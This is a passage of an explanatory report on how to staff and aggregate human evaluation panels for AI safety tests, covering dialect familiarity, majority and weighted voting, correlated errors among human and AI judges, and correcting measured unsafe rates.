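Differences between groups of evaluators can also mislead because one unusually strict person who judges 200 posts can make a whole demographic group look strict. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, allowing for each evaluator's general strictness. In the two datasets it analysed in full, no personal characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Combinations of evaluator and text characteristics mattered more. In one dataset, the number of hateful words in a post influenced older evaluators' ratings more than younger ones'. The method suppresses small effects by design, so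 small differences between groups may still exist. But when the study split another dataset's evaluators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. A group difference found in one study may therefore not recur in the next.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

On the traditional view, every item has a correct verdict, and disagreement is noise from evaluators' mistakes. Researchers remove this noise by taking a majority vote or discarding unreliable evaluators. This approach suits a company that is testing a model against a written policy and needs one verdict per output.

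Other researchers argue for keeping the individual verdicts, an approach called perspectivism. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so it was not just noise. A majority vote also hides minority opinions that may be reasonable. Bazaid and Zubiaga found 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist" among the comments that confused their models. One of the three evaluators had called 14 of these sexist, but a model that agreed with that evaluator would have been marked wrong.

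A test's result can depend on whether predictions are compared with the majority verdict or with the full spread of verdicts. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexist tweets in which six people judged each tweet. The team that ranked highest against the majority verdicts came between 14th and 16th when the organisers compared predictions with the full spread.

Keeping disagreement also has drawbacks. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained smaller models on the share of evaluators who had called a comment sexist, the predictions generally moved closer to the evaluators on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Keeping every verdict also preserves clear mistakes. A Moroccan who reads a Levantine blessing as "go to hell" has misunderstood the dialect, so it would be wrong to record that verdict as a Moroccan perspective.

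Companies should therefore correct slips, misunderstandings and misapplied rules whether they want a single verdict or a range of opinion. They should record differences in values, so that policy writers can see where the policy is unclear or where many evaluators reject it.

### Tests that separate error from perspective

A few extra questions can help identify why a verdict is disputed. The table lists the expected results when the evaluator's verdict is mistaken or contested.

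| Reason for the verdict | Paraphrase of the text | After a gloss | After a reminder of the rule | On a later repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Correct | May change | May change | Often changes |
| Error of understanding | Wrong | Changes | Stays the same | Usually stays the same |
| Error in applying the policy | Correct | Stays the same | Changes | Usually stays the same |
| Difference in values | Correct | Stays the same | Changes only if the evaluator sets their own view aside | Usually stays the same |

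Evaluators must paraphrase the text before they see a gloss (a short explanation of an expression), because the gloss would give the meaning away. Someone who knows the dialect or field should grade the paraphrase without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Evaluators should also explain what the writer is trying to do, because a literal paraphrase can miss a coded threat such as *madoadoa*.

The gloss should explain the expression without implying that the text is safe or unsafe. The conversations in *ModelCitizens* are not glosses in this sense, because GPT-4o wrote a hostile one and a harmless one for each statement. People who changed their verdicts may therefore have been responding to a change in the statement's meaning.

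Evaluators may also treat a gloss as a hint to be lenient, as some workers in the 2019 experiment may have done when they learned a tweet's likely dialect. Researchers can check for this by including both texts that a gloss shows to be harmful and texts that it shows to be harmless. Evaluators who understand the glosses will flag more of the harmful texts and fewer of the harmless ones, which raises d′. Evaluators who have only become more lenient will flag fewer of both.

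Showing an evaluator the same item twice mainly detects slips. An evaluator who thinks *zamel* is always a slur will probably make the same mistake the second time. Bazaid and Zubiaga put their repeats in later batches to make it harder for people to remember their first answer.

A verdict that passes all these tests may still be wrong. One sentence of explanation won't teach an evaluator enough chemistry to judge an answer about nerve agents, and researchers could then mistake a persistent error for a difference in values. They should try the tests first on gold items, where they already know which evaluators are wrong.

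## How much accuracy does a panel lose through unfamiliar members?

When an output has a correct verdict, a company can ask several evaluators and go with the majority, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the result. Whether this works depends on how accurate the evaluators are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. If both hold, the majority's accuracy rises with each pair of members added and approaches 100%.

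Suppose that three evaluators are each right about 87% of texts, as Bergman and Diab's Moroccan evaluators were with Moroccan posts. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 95.4%

In the next case, people who don't know the dialect replace some of the panel's members. We assume these replacements are right 70% of the time.

| Familiar members (87%) | Unfamiliar members (70%) | Accuracy of the majority |
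|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 85.5% |
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% |

The panel with two unfamiliar members is less accurate than its familiar member would be alone. The unfamiliar members change the result only when they both disagree with the familiar one. They overrule a correct verdict on 7.8% of texts (0.87 × 0.3²) and a mistaken one on 6.4% (0.13 × 0.7²), a net loss of about 1.5 percentage points.

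The same comparison gives the break-even point. If the familiar member's accuracy is p and each of the others' is q, the others help only if

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)²

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − q)² gives

(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

When p is 87%, the right-hand side is 6.69, so q/(1 − q) must be above 2.59, which means q must be above about 72%. Two members at 75% would raise the panel's accuracy to 88.9%.

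Medical data show a similar pattern. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) simulated 250 panels of each size from three to nine, using the verdicts of 13 chiropractors and radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower back. Every panel did better than its average member, but three-person panels beat their best member only when the three were about equally accurate.

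Overall accuracy can also rise while detection falls. Suppose that 10% of outputs are unsafe, and that three evaluators each detect 40% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Each is right 89.5% of the time, mostly by passing safe outputs. A majority vote raises overall accuracy to 92.9% but lowers the detection rate to 35.2%, because each member misses more than half of the unsafe outputs. Condorcet's condition has to hold for unsafe outputs separately, and evaluators who miss most of the coded threats in a dialect don't meet it.

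In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 professional analysts and 36 novices judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. Majority voting reduced both missed matches and false matches among the analysts. Among the novices, it reduced missed matches but increased false ones, presumably because many of them mistook the same similar-looking prints for matches.

### Weighting the votes

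A simple majority gives the familiar evaluator's vote no more weight than anyone else's. If errors are independent and the two verdicts are equally likely to be correct, the best rule multiplies each vote by

log(p/(1 − p))

where p is that evaluator's accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush. With natural logarithms, the weight is 1.90 at 87% accuracy and 0.85 at 70%. Two unfamiliar evaluators together have a weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the familiar one, and the panel's accuracy is 87%. This is the break-even condition again in logarithms. Weighting prevents the loss, but the company has paid for two verdicts that make no difference.

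Unfamiliar evaluators' votes begin to matter when four of them join one familiar evaluator. This panel of five is 88.2% accurate by simple majority and 89.4% accurate with the best weights, still well below the 95.4% of three familiar evaluators.

Some projects weight annotators by their accuracy. In *Crowd-OM* (2026), a system for checking links between databases of concepts, an annotator's weight is the share of items with known answers that they answered correctly. In the three-person panel, the two unfamiliar members would have a combined weight of 1.40 against the familiar member's 0.87, so the result would be the same as a simple majority.

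A single accuracy figure is also too crude for safety work, because an evaluator's flags and passes can differ in how informative they are. The weight of a flag is log(detection rate/false-flag rate), and the weight of a pass is log((1 − detection rate)/(1 − false-flag rate)). An evaluator with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-flag rate has weights of 2.89 for a flag and −2.25 for a pass. For a second evaluator with a 60% detection rate and the same false-flag rate, the weights are 2.48 and −0.87. The second evaluator's flags are almost as informative as the first's, but their passes are much less informative.

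The company must estimate these rates from gold items. With 50 items, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 87% is about 9 points. An evaluator who got all 20 items right on a short test would get an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which makes the weight log(21/1), or about 3.

### More evaluators

If familiar evaluators are scarce, a company might hire more unfamiliar ones instead. Seven independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time reach 87.4% accuracy by majority vote, about the same as one familiar evaluator.

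There is some evidence that larger groups can make up for less expertise. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, individual doctors and medical students diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly, compared with 85.6% for pooled lists from groups of nine. Groups of nine without any attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) still reached 82.1%, and the difference could have been due to chance. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* found that the majority verdicts of experts and junior raters judging research were about equally accurate, at 41.6% and 40.8% on a four-way choice. When the researchers cut the junior panels to the size of the expert ones, their accuracy fell to 36.1%.

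Pooling also helps with faces. Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole (2023), in *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification*, found that combining people's decisions substantially improved identification of both other-race and own-race faces. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), participants completed the same face-matching task three times. Combining each person's own answers improved accuracy, and combining different people's answers improved it more.

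These gains depend on evaluators making different mistakes. People who vote in secret may still make the same ones, since they may share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Suppose that unfamiliar evaluators are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of texts, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a phrase misleads nearly everyone who doesn't know the dialect. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A panel of three reaches 73.6%. Larger panels approach 75% but never pass it, because the majority gets nearly all the misleading texts wrong, so a panel of any size would be less accurate than one familiar evaluator.

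### Shared errors

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent evaluators a panel is worth:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of evaluators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent evaluators. Hiring more can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which here is 2.

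Unfamiliar evaluators may well make correlated errors if they rely on the same familiar insults, as Keleg and colleagues' results suggest. In the panel with one familiar member and two unfamiliar ones, a correlation of 0.5 between the unfamiliar members' errors lowers the majority's accuracy from 85.5% to 77.8%. If those two always make the same mistakes, their votes decide every outcome and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

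The best measurements come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence in each pair related to the first. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, it would have been correct about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

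Kohli estimated that people did better, with a panel of ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But Kohli drew the ten verdicts at random from all the answers to each item, which treats the annotators as interchangeable, so the method can't reveal a group of annotators who tend to make the same mistakes. And if most of the 100 people misunderstood a sentence, their mistake counted as the correct answer.

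A unanimous panel may still be fairly reliable if its members know the language. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert agreed with the majority of German-speaking crowdworkers on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of the items where they were unanimous. The study did not include people with poor German, whose unanimous answers might be less reliable.

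A panel's effective number of independent votes does not determine its accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 versions of AI judges worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. A company should therefore measure correlation separately for each dialect or field, since evaluators whose errors look unrelated across all texts may share most of their errors in one dialect.

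Correlation also matters when a company compares two models. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, one set of answers seemed significantly better when every vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when each item was counted once. Ten verdicts on each of 100 texts are less informative than one verdict on each of 1,000 texts.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

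Companies with few gold items may try to work out from the votes themselves which evaluators are accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the standard method, originally for errors in patients' records. Applied to safety verdicts, it has four steps:

1. Give each text a provisional verdict, usually the majority's.
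2. Treat the provisional verdicts as correct and calculate each evaluator's detection and false-flag rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each text is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing, counting each text as partly safe and partly unsafe according to its probability.

Step 3 multiplies the prior odds that a text is unsafe by one ratio for each evaluator. The ratio is detection rate/false-flag rate if the evaluator flagged the text, and (1 − detection rate)/(1 − false-flag rate) if they passed it.

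Dawid and Skene's method can work very well when errors are independent. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a crowd with a few perfect experts and many people who guess at random. If there are too few experts, the majority vote is close to guessing, but the method can find them because their verdicts agree with one another.

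Shared misunderstanding has the opposite effect. Suppose again that 20 of 100 texts are unsafe. Two evaluators who don't know the dialect miss the same ten, while a third, who speaks it, flags all 20. In step 1, the majority labels only ten texts unsafe. In step 2, the first two evaluators therefore appear perfect, and the dialect speaker appears to have wrongly flagged ten of 90 safe texts, a false-flag rate of 11%. In step 3, the two apparently perfect evaluators decide every disputed text, so the labels stay the same and the method stops with the only accurate evaluator rated lowest.

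The method would stop at the correct answer if it started from the dialect speaker's verdicts instead, but the company would have to know in advance whom to trust. It could not learn this from the votes alone, because the wrong answer fits the statistical model better. If the dialect speaker is right, each of the others missed ten of the 20 unsafe texts. Two people who each missed ten at random would miss the same ten about once in 185,000 cases. The model assumes independent errors, so it counts the match as evidence that the ten texts are safe.

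In practice, how well the method works depends on the kind of errors. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used five annotators per item, from a pool that included a few hostile ones. The method recovered 94.4% of correct labels, compared with 87.3% for majority voting. With Kohli's nine AI judges, whose errors were strongly correlated, it was slightly worse than majority voting on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

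Mixing categories can also make the method less accurate than majority voting. In another of Gao and Zhou's examples, half the workers know one type of item and guess on the other, and the other half do the reverse. If one type is rare, the method estimates workers' accuracy mainly from the common type and gives too little weight to those who know the rare one. A company could avoid this by running the method separately for each dialect, but it would have fewer texts for estimating each evaluator's accuracy. To correct a shared misunderstanding, it would need gold items that include the expressions unfamiliar evaluators miss.

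### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known argument for companies to worry less about each member's ability comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which modelled teams searching for the best solution to a problem. A team chosen at random from a large and varied pool outperformed a team of the best individuals. The best individuals tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, while the varied team had someone who could make further progress.

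The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the mathematical case was fundamentally flawed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives counterexamples that arise when some of the theorem's assumptions are removed, and proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the original simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

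Even if Hong and Page's theorem is sound, it applies poorly to safety panels. It assumes that all the problem solvers can recognise a better solution once someone finds it. Evaluators who don't know a dialect lack that ability, and they can outvote the person who has it.

Diversity helps a panel if it makes the members' errors less correlated. Suppose a company adds two people to an evaluator who is right 87% of the time. If both are equally accurate but make the same mistakes as the first, the panel stays at 87%. If they are right only 80% of the time but their mistakes are independent, it reaches 91.8%.

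Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies shared many of their errors and were worth only 1.4 independent judges on each of two tests, one general and one on safety. Adding three other leading models and five weaker ones raised the number of independent judges to 3.8 on the general test and 3.1 on the safety test. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5% on the general test but rose from 68.0% to 71.3% on the safety test. The leading models were far more accurate than the weaker ones on the general test but only slightly more accurate on the safety test, so adding weaker models lowered the panel's average ability more on the general test.

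### Misleading comparisons between languages

Unfamiliar evaluators can also distort the overall share of outputs that a test reports as unsafe. That share has two parts, the unsafe outputs that evaluators detect and the safe ones they wrongly flag:

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in each of three languages, but the evaluators differ.

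| Language | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| C | 60% | 15% | 19.5% |

The model appears safest in language B and almost twice as dangerous in language C, although it behaves the same in all three languages. Language B's figure is also the closest to the truth, even though its evaluators are worse than language A's. Per 100 outputs, language B's evaluators miss four unsafe ones and wrongly flag 4.5 safe ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total is almost correct despite 8.5 wrong verdicts.

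A company that knows the two error rates can correct the total. Rearranging the equation gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate)/(detection rate − false-flag rate)

For language C, this is (0.195 − 0.15)/(0.60 − 0.15), or 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for AI judges and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's work in 1978. For a panel, the company should use the majority verdict's detection and false-flag rates, not the individual members'.

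The correction becomes unstable when the detection rate is close to the false-flag rate, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies errors in the estimates. If the two rates are 10 points apart, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. If they are equal, the evaluators cannot tell safe outputs from unsafe ones and the formula gives no answer.

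Too few gold items can make the corrected figures unreliable well before that. With 100 safe gold items, an estimated false-flag rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the company measured language C's rate as 10%, the corrected figure would be 19%, and if it measured 20%, the corrected figure would be an impossible −1.3%. The same five-point errors in language A would give results from about 4% to 15%. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the judge's error rates rested on only three examples in one dataset, and three of that dataset's four corrected figures fell below zero.

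Researchers sometimes replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. The paper also recalculates each corrected figure 10,000 times with resampled data, so that the margins of error include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. A company comparing languages needs similar margins, because testing one group of evaluators on too few gold items can by itself make two corrected figures look different.

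A low detection rate is a problem even with many gold items. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known types of defect in customer-service conversations. As a rough illustration, if such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from that. Similarly, if evaluators flag nothing in a dialect they barely know, the company has learned almost nothing about the model's safety in that dialect.

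The gold items must also resemble the outputs in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that those rates stay the same. If a new model's harmful advice is worded more politely, evaluators may detect 40% of its unsafe outputs instead of 60%. With a 5% false-flag rate and a true unsafe rate of 10%, they would flag 8.5% of outputs. A company that corrected this figure using the old 60% detection rate would estimate that 6.4% of outputs were unsafe, so the new model would appear safer than it is.

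## How should an evaluation panel be put together?

A company building a panel has to decide which languages, dialects and fields to test, who is accurate enough to judge each of them, and what to do when evaluators are unsure or disagree. Bergman and Diab make eight recommendations that cover much of this. They advise researchers to collect text that represents the users, write clear training materials, recruit evaluators who resemble those users, and test the evaluators' proficiency. They also recommend sending texts to evaluators familiar with that kind of text, letting evaluators send back misrouted texts, auditing the finished verdicts, and looking after the evaluators' well-being. The advice comes from a single project, and they did not measure how much each recommendation improves accuracy.

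### Listing and weighting the categories

A company should start by listing the languages, dialects and fields its system will have to handle, because it can't find suitable evaluators for a category it has overlooked. It then has to decide how many test items to give each category. If it based this on usage alone, rare but dangerous subjects would get very few items.

Suppose that 10% of the questions to an Arabic chatbot are medical, and the company decides that a bad medical answer matters five times as much as a bad answer to an everyday question. Multiplying each category's share of use by its severity divides a 1,000-item test like this:

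| Category | Share of use | Severity | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions in Egyptian Arabic | 70% | 1 | 500 |
| Everyday questions in Moroccan Arabic | 20% | 1 | 143 |
| Medical questions in Egyptian Arabic | 8% | 5 | 286 |
| Medical questions in Moroccan Arabic | 2% | 5 | 71 |

The smallest category may still need more items. With 71 outputs, an unsafe rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

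The company also has to undo the weighting when it reports an overall rate. If the unsafe rates in the four rows were 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, about 2.9% of the test outputs would be unsafe, compared with 1.7% of the answers users receive.

### Testing the evaluators

Each category needs both safe and unsafe gold items. Someone who knows the category should write them and a second person who knows it should check them, and neither should be on the panel. Some items should contain local meanings or technical traps that outsiders miss. Otherwise people who understand only the easy texts will pass. Gold items also go out of date as coded language changes, as it did in Kenya between the 2007 and 2022 elections.

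A language certificate is a poor substitute for such a test. Bergman and Diab warn that many off-the-shelf Arabic tests cover only Modern Standard Arabic. They also recommend checking that evaluators know the language of the instructions. In their own project, they tried out the questions with experts and then replaced "MSA" with the Arabic name for Modern Standard Arabic.

Short tests are quick to run but let many weak candidates through. With 20 items and a pass mark of 17, about 74% of candidates with a true accuracy of 87% would pass, but so would about 23% of those with a true accuracy of 75%. With 100 items and a pass mark of 82, about 94% of the stronger candidates and 6% of the weaker ones would pass.

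A company may also want to know whether familiar evaluators as a group are more accurate than unfamiliar ones, since otherwise it has no reason to pay for routing. The number of judgements it needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 87% and 75%,

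n = 7.85 × (0.113 + 0.188) / 0.0144 ≈ 164

A smaller difference takes far more judgements to detect, with about 819 per group needed to tell 87% from 82%. These must all be judgements of unsafe outputs if the company wants to compare detection rates, and it also needs judgements of safe outputs to compare false-flag rates.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be correlated. If each evaluator judges 16 items, and the correlation between the results of any two of their judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by 1 + 15 × 0.1, or 2.5. Each group then needs 410 judgements, from about 26 people.

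In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings of social-media comments to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its answers altered at random. The comments had been rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy to 2,500, from the 500 that seemed enough when the analysis ignored who had given each rating.

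### How finely to divide categories

Bergman and Diab recommend routing Arabic to evaluators at least by its six broad dialect groups (Iraqi, Levantine, Maghrebi, Gulf, Yemeni and Egyptian), and by country where political or social context matters. A broad group can be too wide for one evaluator. Algerian Arabic is Maghrebi, but Moroccans and Tunisians often can't understand it because of new vocabulary from Algeria's own politics.

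People within a country also differ. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations in nine varieties of English, defined by country, and left differences within countries to future work. Its three Nigerian annotators included one each from the Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa ethnic groups. Recruiting this way is sensible in a large country, but one person per group is too few to show whether the groups read Nigerian English differently.

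A company can use gold items to decide whether to divide a category. If people from one part of the category make clearly more mistakes on texts from another part, the company should divide it. Otherwise, it can keep the category whole, which makes recruiting easier.

The company can't run this check everywhere, because the number of judgements needed grows with the square of the number of categories. If six groups of evaluators each gave 164 judgements on each of six dialects, the company would need 5,904 judgements. For ten countries it would need 16,400. So it should start with the divisions between groups where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

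### Routing, skipping and disputes

Matching evaluators to dialects is easier in a safety test than in content moderation, because the company usually chooses the prompts and so knows their dialect. The company should send the whole conversation to someone who knows that dialect, even if the answer looks like standard language. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues thought a model should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in its replies. An answer to a question in Nigerian English may therefore be easy for any English speaker to read, but an evaluator who misunderstands the question can't tell whether the answer is safe.

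If the test uses real users' conversations, the company first has to identify each conversation's dialect, and software makes many mistakes at this. In *DialectLLM*, Claude Opus 4.1 labelled 33% of the Canadian conversations as Canadian and 31% as American. Newer models may do better, but some short conversations fit several dialects equally well.

Keleg and colleagues propose a less demanding rule for Arabic, under which only strongly dialectal text goes to native speakers of the dialect and the rest goes to any Arabic speaker. How much text any Arabic speaker could rate depends on the source. In their data, 63% of deleted comments from Al Jazeera's website were close to standard Arabic, with a dialect score below 0.1, compared with 10% of one set of YouTube comments.

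The rule has a weakness because Keleg and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy. Recognizing a threat in nearly standard Arabic may still require knowing about a local event or nickname. A company that adopts the rule should have native speakers check a random sample of the low-scoring texts.

Evaluators also need a way to decline to judge an output. Aroyo and colleagues began each task by asking whether the conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic. In the joint exercise by government bodies, Vij and colleagues added an "N.A." label for cases that fitted neither verdict. Separate labels for "I don't understand this" and "the policy doesn't cover this" would be better, because the first calls for a different evaluator and the second for a clearer rule. Evaluators should receive the same pay for skipping as for judging, or they will have a reason to guess.

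Someone else then has to judge the skipped outputs. Suppose evaluators skip 200 of 1,000 outputs and find 2% of the other 800 unsafe. If 20% of the skipped outputs are unsafe, the true rate is 5.6%, nearly three times the 2% the company would report if it left out the skipped outputs. Evaluators won't notice every text they misunderstand, so the company should also hide gold items among their ordinary work.

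When two evaluators disagree, a third who knows the category should decide without seeing their verdicts. Adding people unfamiliar with the category and taking a vote could overrule the one person who understood the text. If evaluators who know the category still disagree after discussing the text's meaning, the people who write the policy should decide what it requires.

### More items or more evaluators?

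With a fixed budget, a company can buy one verdict on each of many outputs or several verdicts on each of a few. Covering more outputs is usually better for estimating the overall unsafe rate. If the budget covers 1,000 verdicts and the unsafe rate is about 20%, one verdict on each of 1,000 outputs gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. If two people's verdicts on the same output have a correlation of 0.5, five verdicts on each of 200 outputs are equivalent to only 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 333, independent verdicts, and the margin of error is 4.3 points.

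*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in repeated studies, results were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that whether it helps more to add items or to add ratings per item depends on the measure. They simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, based on real ratings of offensive and toxic text. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, adding items helped most. When they measured each model's average distance from the human ratings, adding ratings per item helped most, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 people to rate each one.

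An item's average rating varies less when more people rate it. This matters when measuring distance, but a small change in the average seldom alters which model is closer.

When outputs are tested against a written policy, a correct verdict on each one matters more than a full picture of opinion. One qualified evaluator per output is therefore a reasonable default, with a second verdict in the most dangerous categories and on a random sample of the rest. The sample must include outputs that the first evaluator passed, because any harm that evaluator missed will be among them. A company that wants to know how opinion varies needs many more people per output.

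### Should every evaluator be an insider?

If everyone on a panel belongs to the community whose dialect they judge, they may share its biases. Bergman and Diab acknowledge that their Moroccan evaluators' leniency with Moroccan posts could by itself be a reason not to assign people posts in their own dialect. They still recommend doing so, because the varieties of Arabic differ so much and these evaluators were most accurate on Moroccan posts.

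Insiders may also overlook a dangerous practice because it is customary. In some communities people give honey to newborn babies, which can cause botulism. An evaluator from such a community might pass an AI answer that recommends it, while a doctor from another country would flag it. But the doctor would recognize the danger because of medical knowledge, and an outsider without that knowledge might see nothing wrong. The dialect studies provide no direct evidence that outsiders notice harm that insiders miss.

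A mixed panel could use both kinds of knowledge by giving its members separate roles. Someone who knows the dialect or field would explain what the output means, what a local reader would take from it and whether it has another plausible reading, without giving a verdict. Someone trained in the policy would then read the output and the explanation and decide.

As an invented example, suppose an insider explains outputs correctly 95% of the time and a second person applies the policy correctly 92% of the time. Both steps are then right for 87.4% of outputs. An insider who works alone, with the same understanding but only 85% accuracy in applying the policy, gets both right for 80.8%. Separating the roles helps only if the second person is better at applying the policy. The insider's leniency could also affect the explanation, for instance if they describe a threat as "just a joke". A company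 should test both arrangements on gold items before paying two people for every verdict.

### When familiar evaluators are scarce

Some categories have few qualified evaluators. Keleg and colleagues note that recruiting speakers of some Arabic dialects can be hard because of the conditions in their countries. The most direct solution is to pay speakers or specialists to work remotely. Even a few can help a lot if they write gold items, settle disputes and check samples of other evaluators' verdicts. They will also read a large share of the harmful material, so they especially need the rest periods and psychological support that Bergman and Diab recommend.

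Training makes most sense for people who nearly qualify, such as speakers of a neighbouring dialect. After practising with feedback, they should retake the qualification test with new items.

Someone who is fluent in the target language and also reads the original needs to check machine translations. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team machine-translated prompts into Cantonese, and a native speaker had to correct them heavily because the software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin.

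Hiring more evaluators who are unfamiliar with the outputs is probably the worst use of the money. RAND found that an AI judge with a single scoring guide matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The AI judge may also misjudge outputs in a rare dialect, so the company should spend the savings on a few evaluators who know the dialect.

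If a company can't find a suitable evaluator, it should narrow its claim. Bergman and Diab advise researchers without the resources for good annotation to reduce their system's coverage. Similarly, a company that has tested a model only in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic should claim that the model passed in those dialects, not that it is safe in Arabic.

### Official requirements and published results

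The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most detailed requirements for evaluators. It applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and requires companies to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. A PhD, recognised publications or three years of relevant work can serve as evidence. Companies must also appoint qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they search properly and find nobody suitable.

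The code's appendix on model evaluations and its glossary contain no requirement about evaluators' languages or dialects. This matters most when testing for manipulation, because whether a text is persuasive or threatening can depend on idiom. A company could follow the appendix closely and still have English speakers judge Swahili outputs through a translation, even though the code arguably covers language indirectly by requiring test results to be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.

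The code also relies on credentials, which don't show how accurately someone judges AI outputs. To avoid bias in human labels, it suggests hiding information from evaluators or reporting how often they agree. But evaluators who share a misunderstanding will also agree. Companies may comply with the law without following the code, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

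Other official guidance focuses on automated tests. The US standards agency NIST covers automated benchmarks in AI 800-2. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that document and advises evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample. This advice does not specify which languages or fields those people should know, and the guidance does not cover tests that require specialist assessors.

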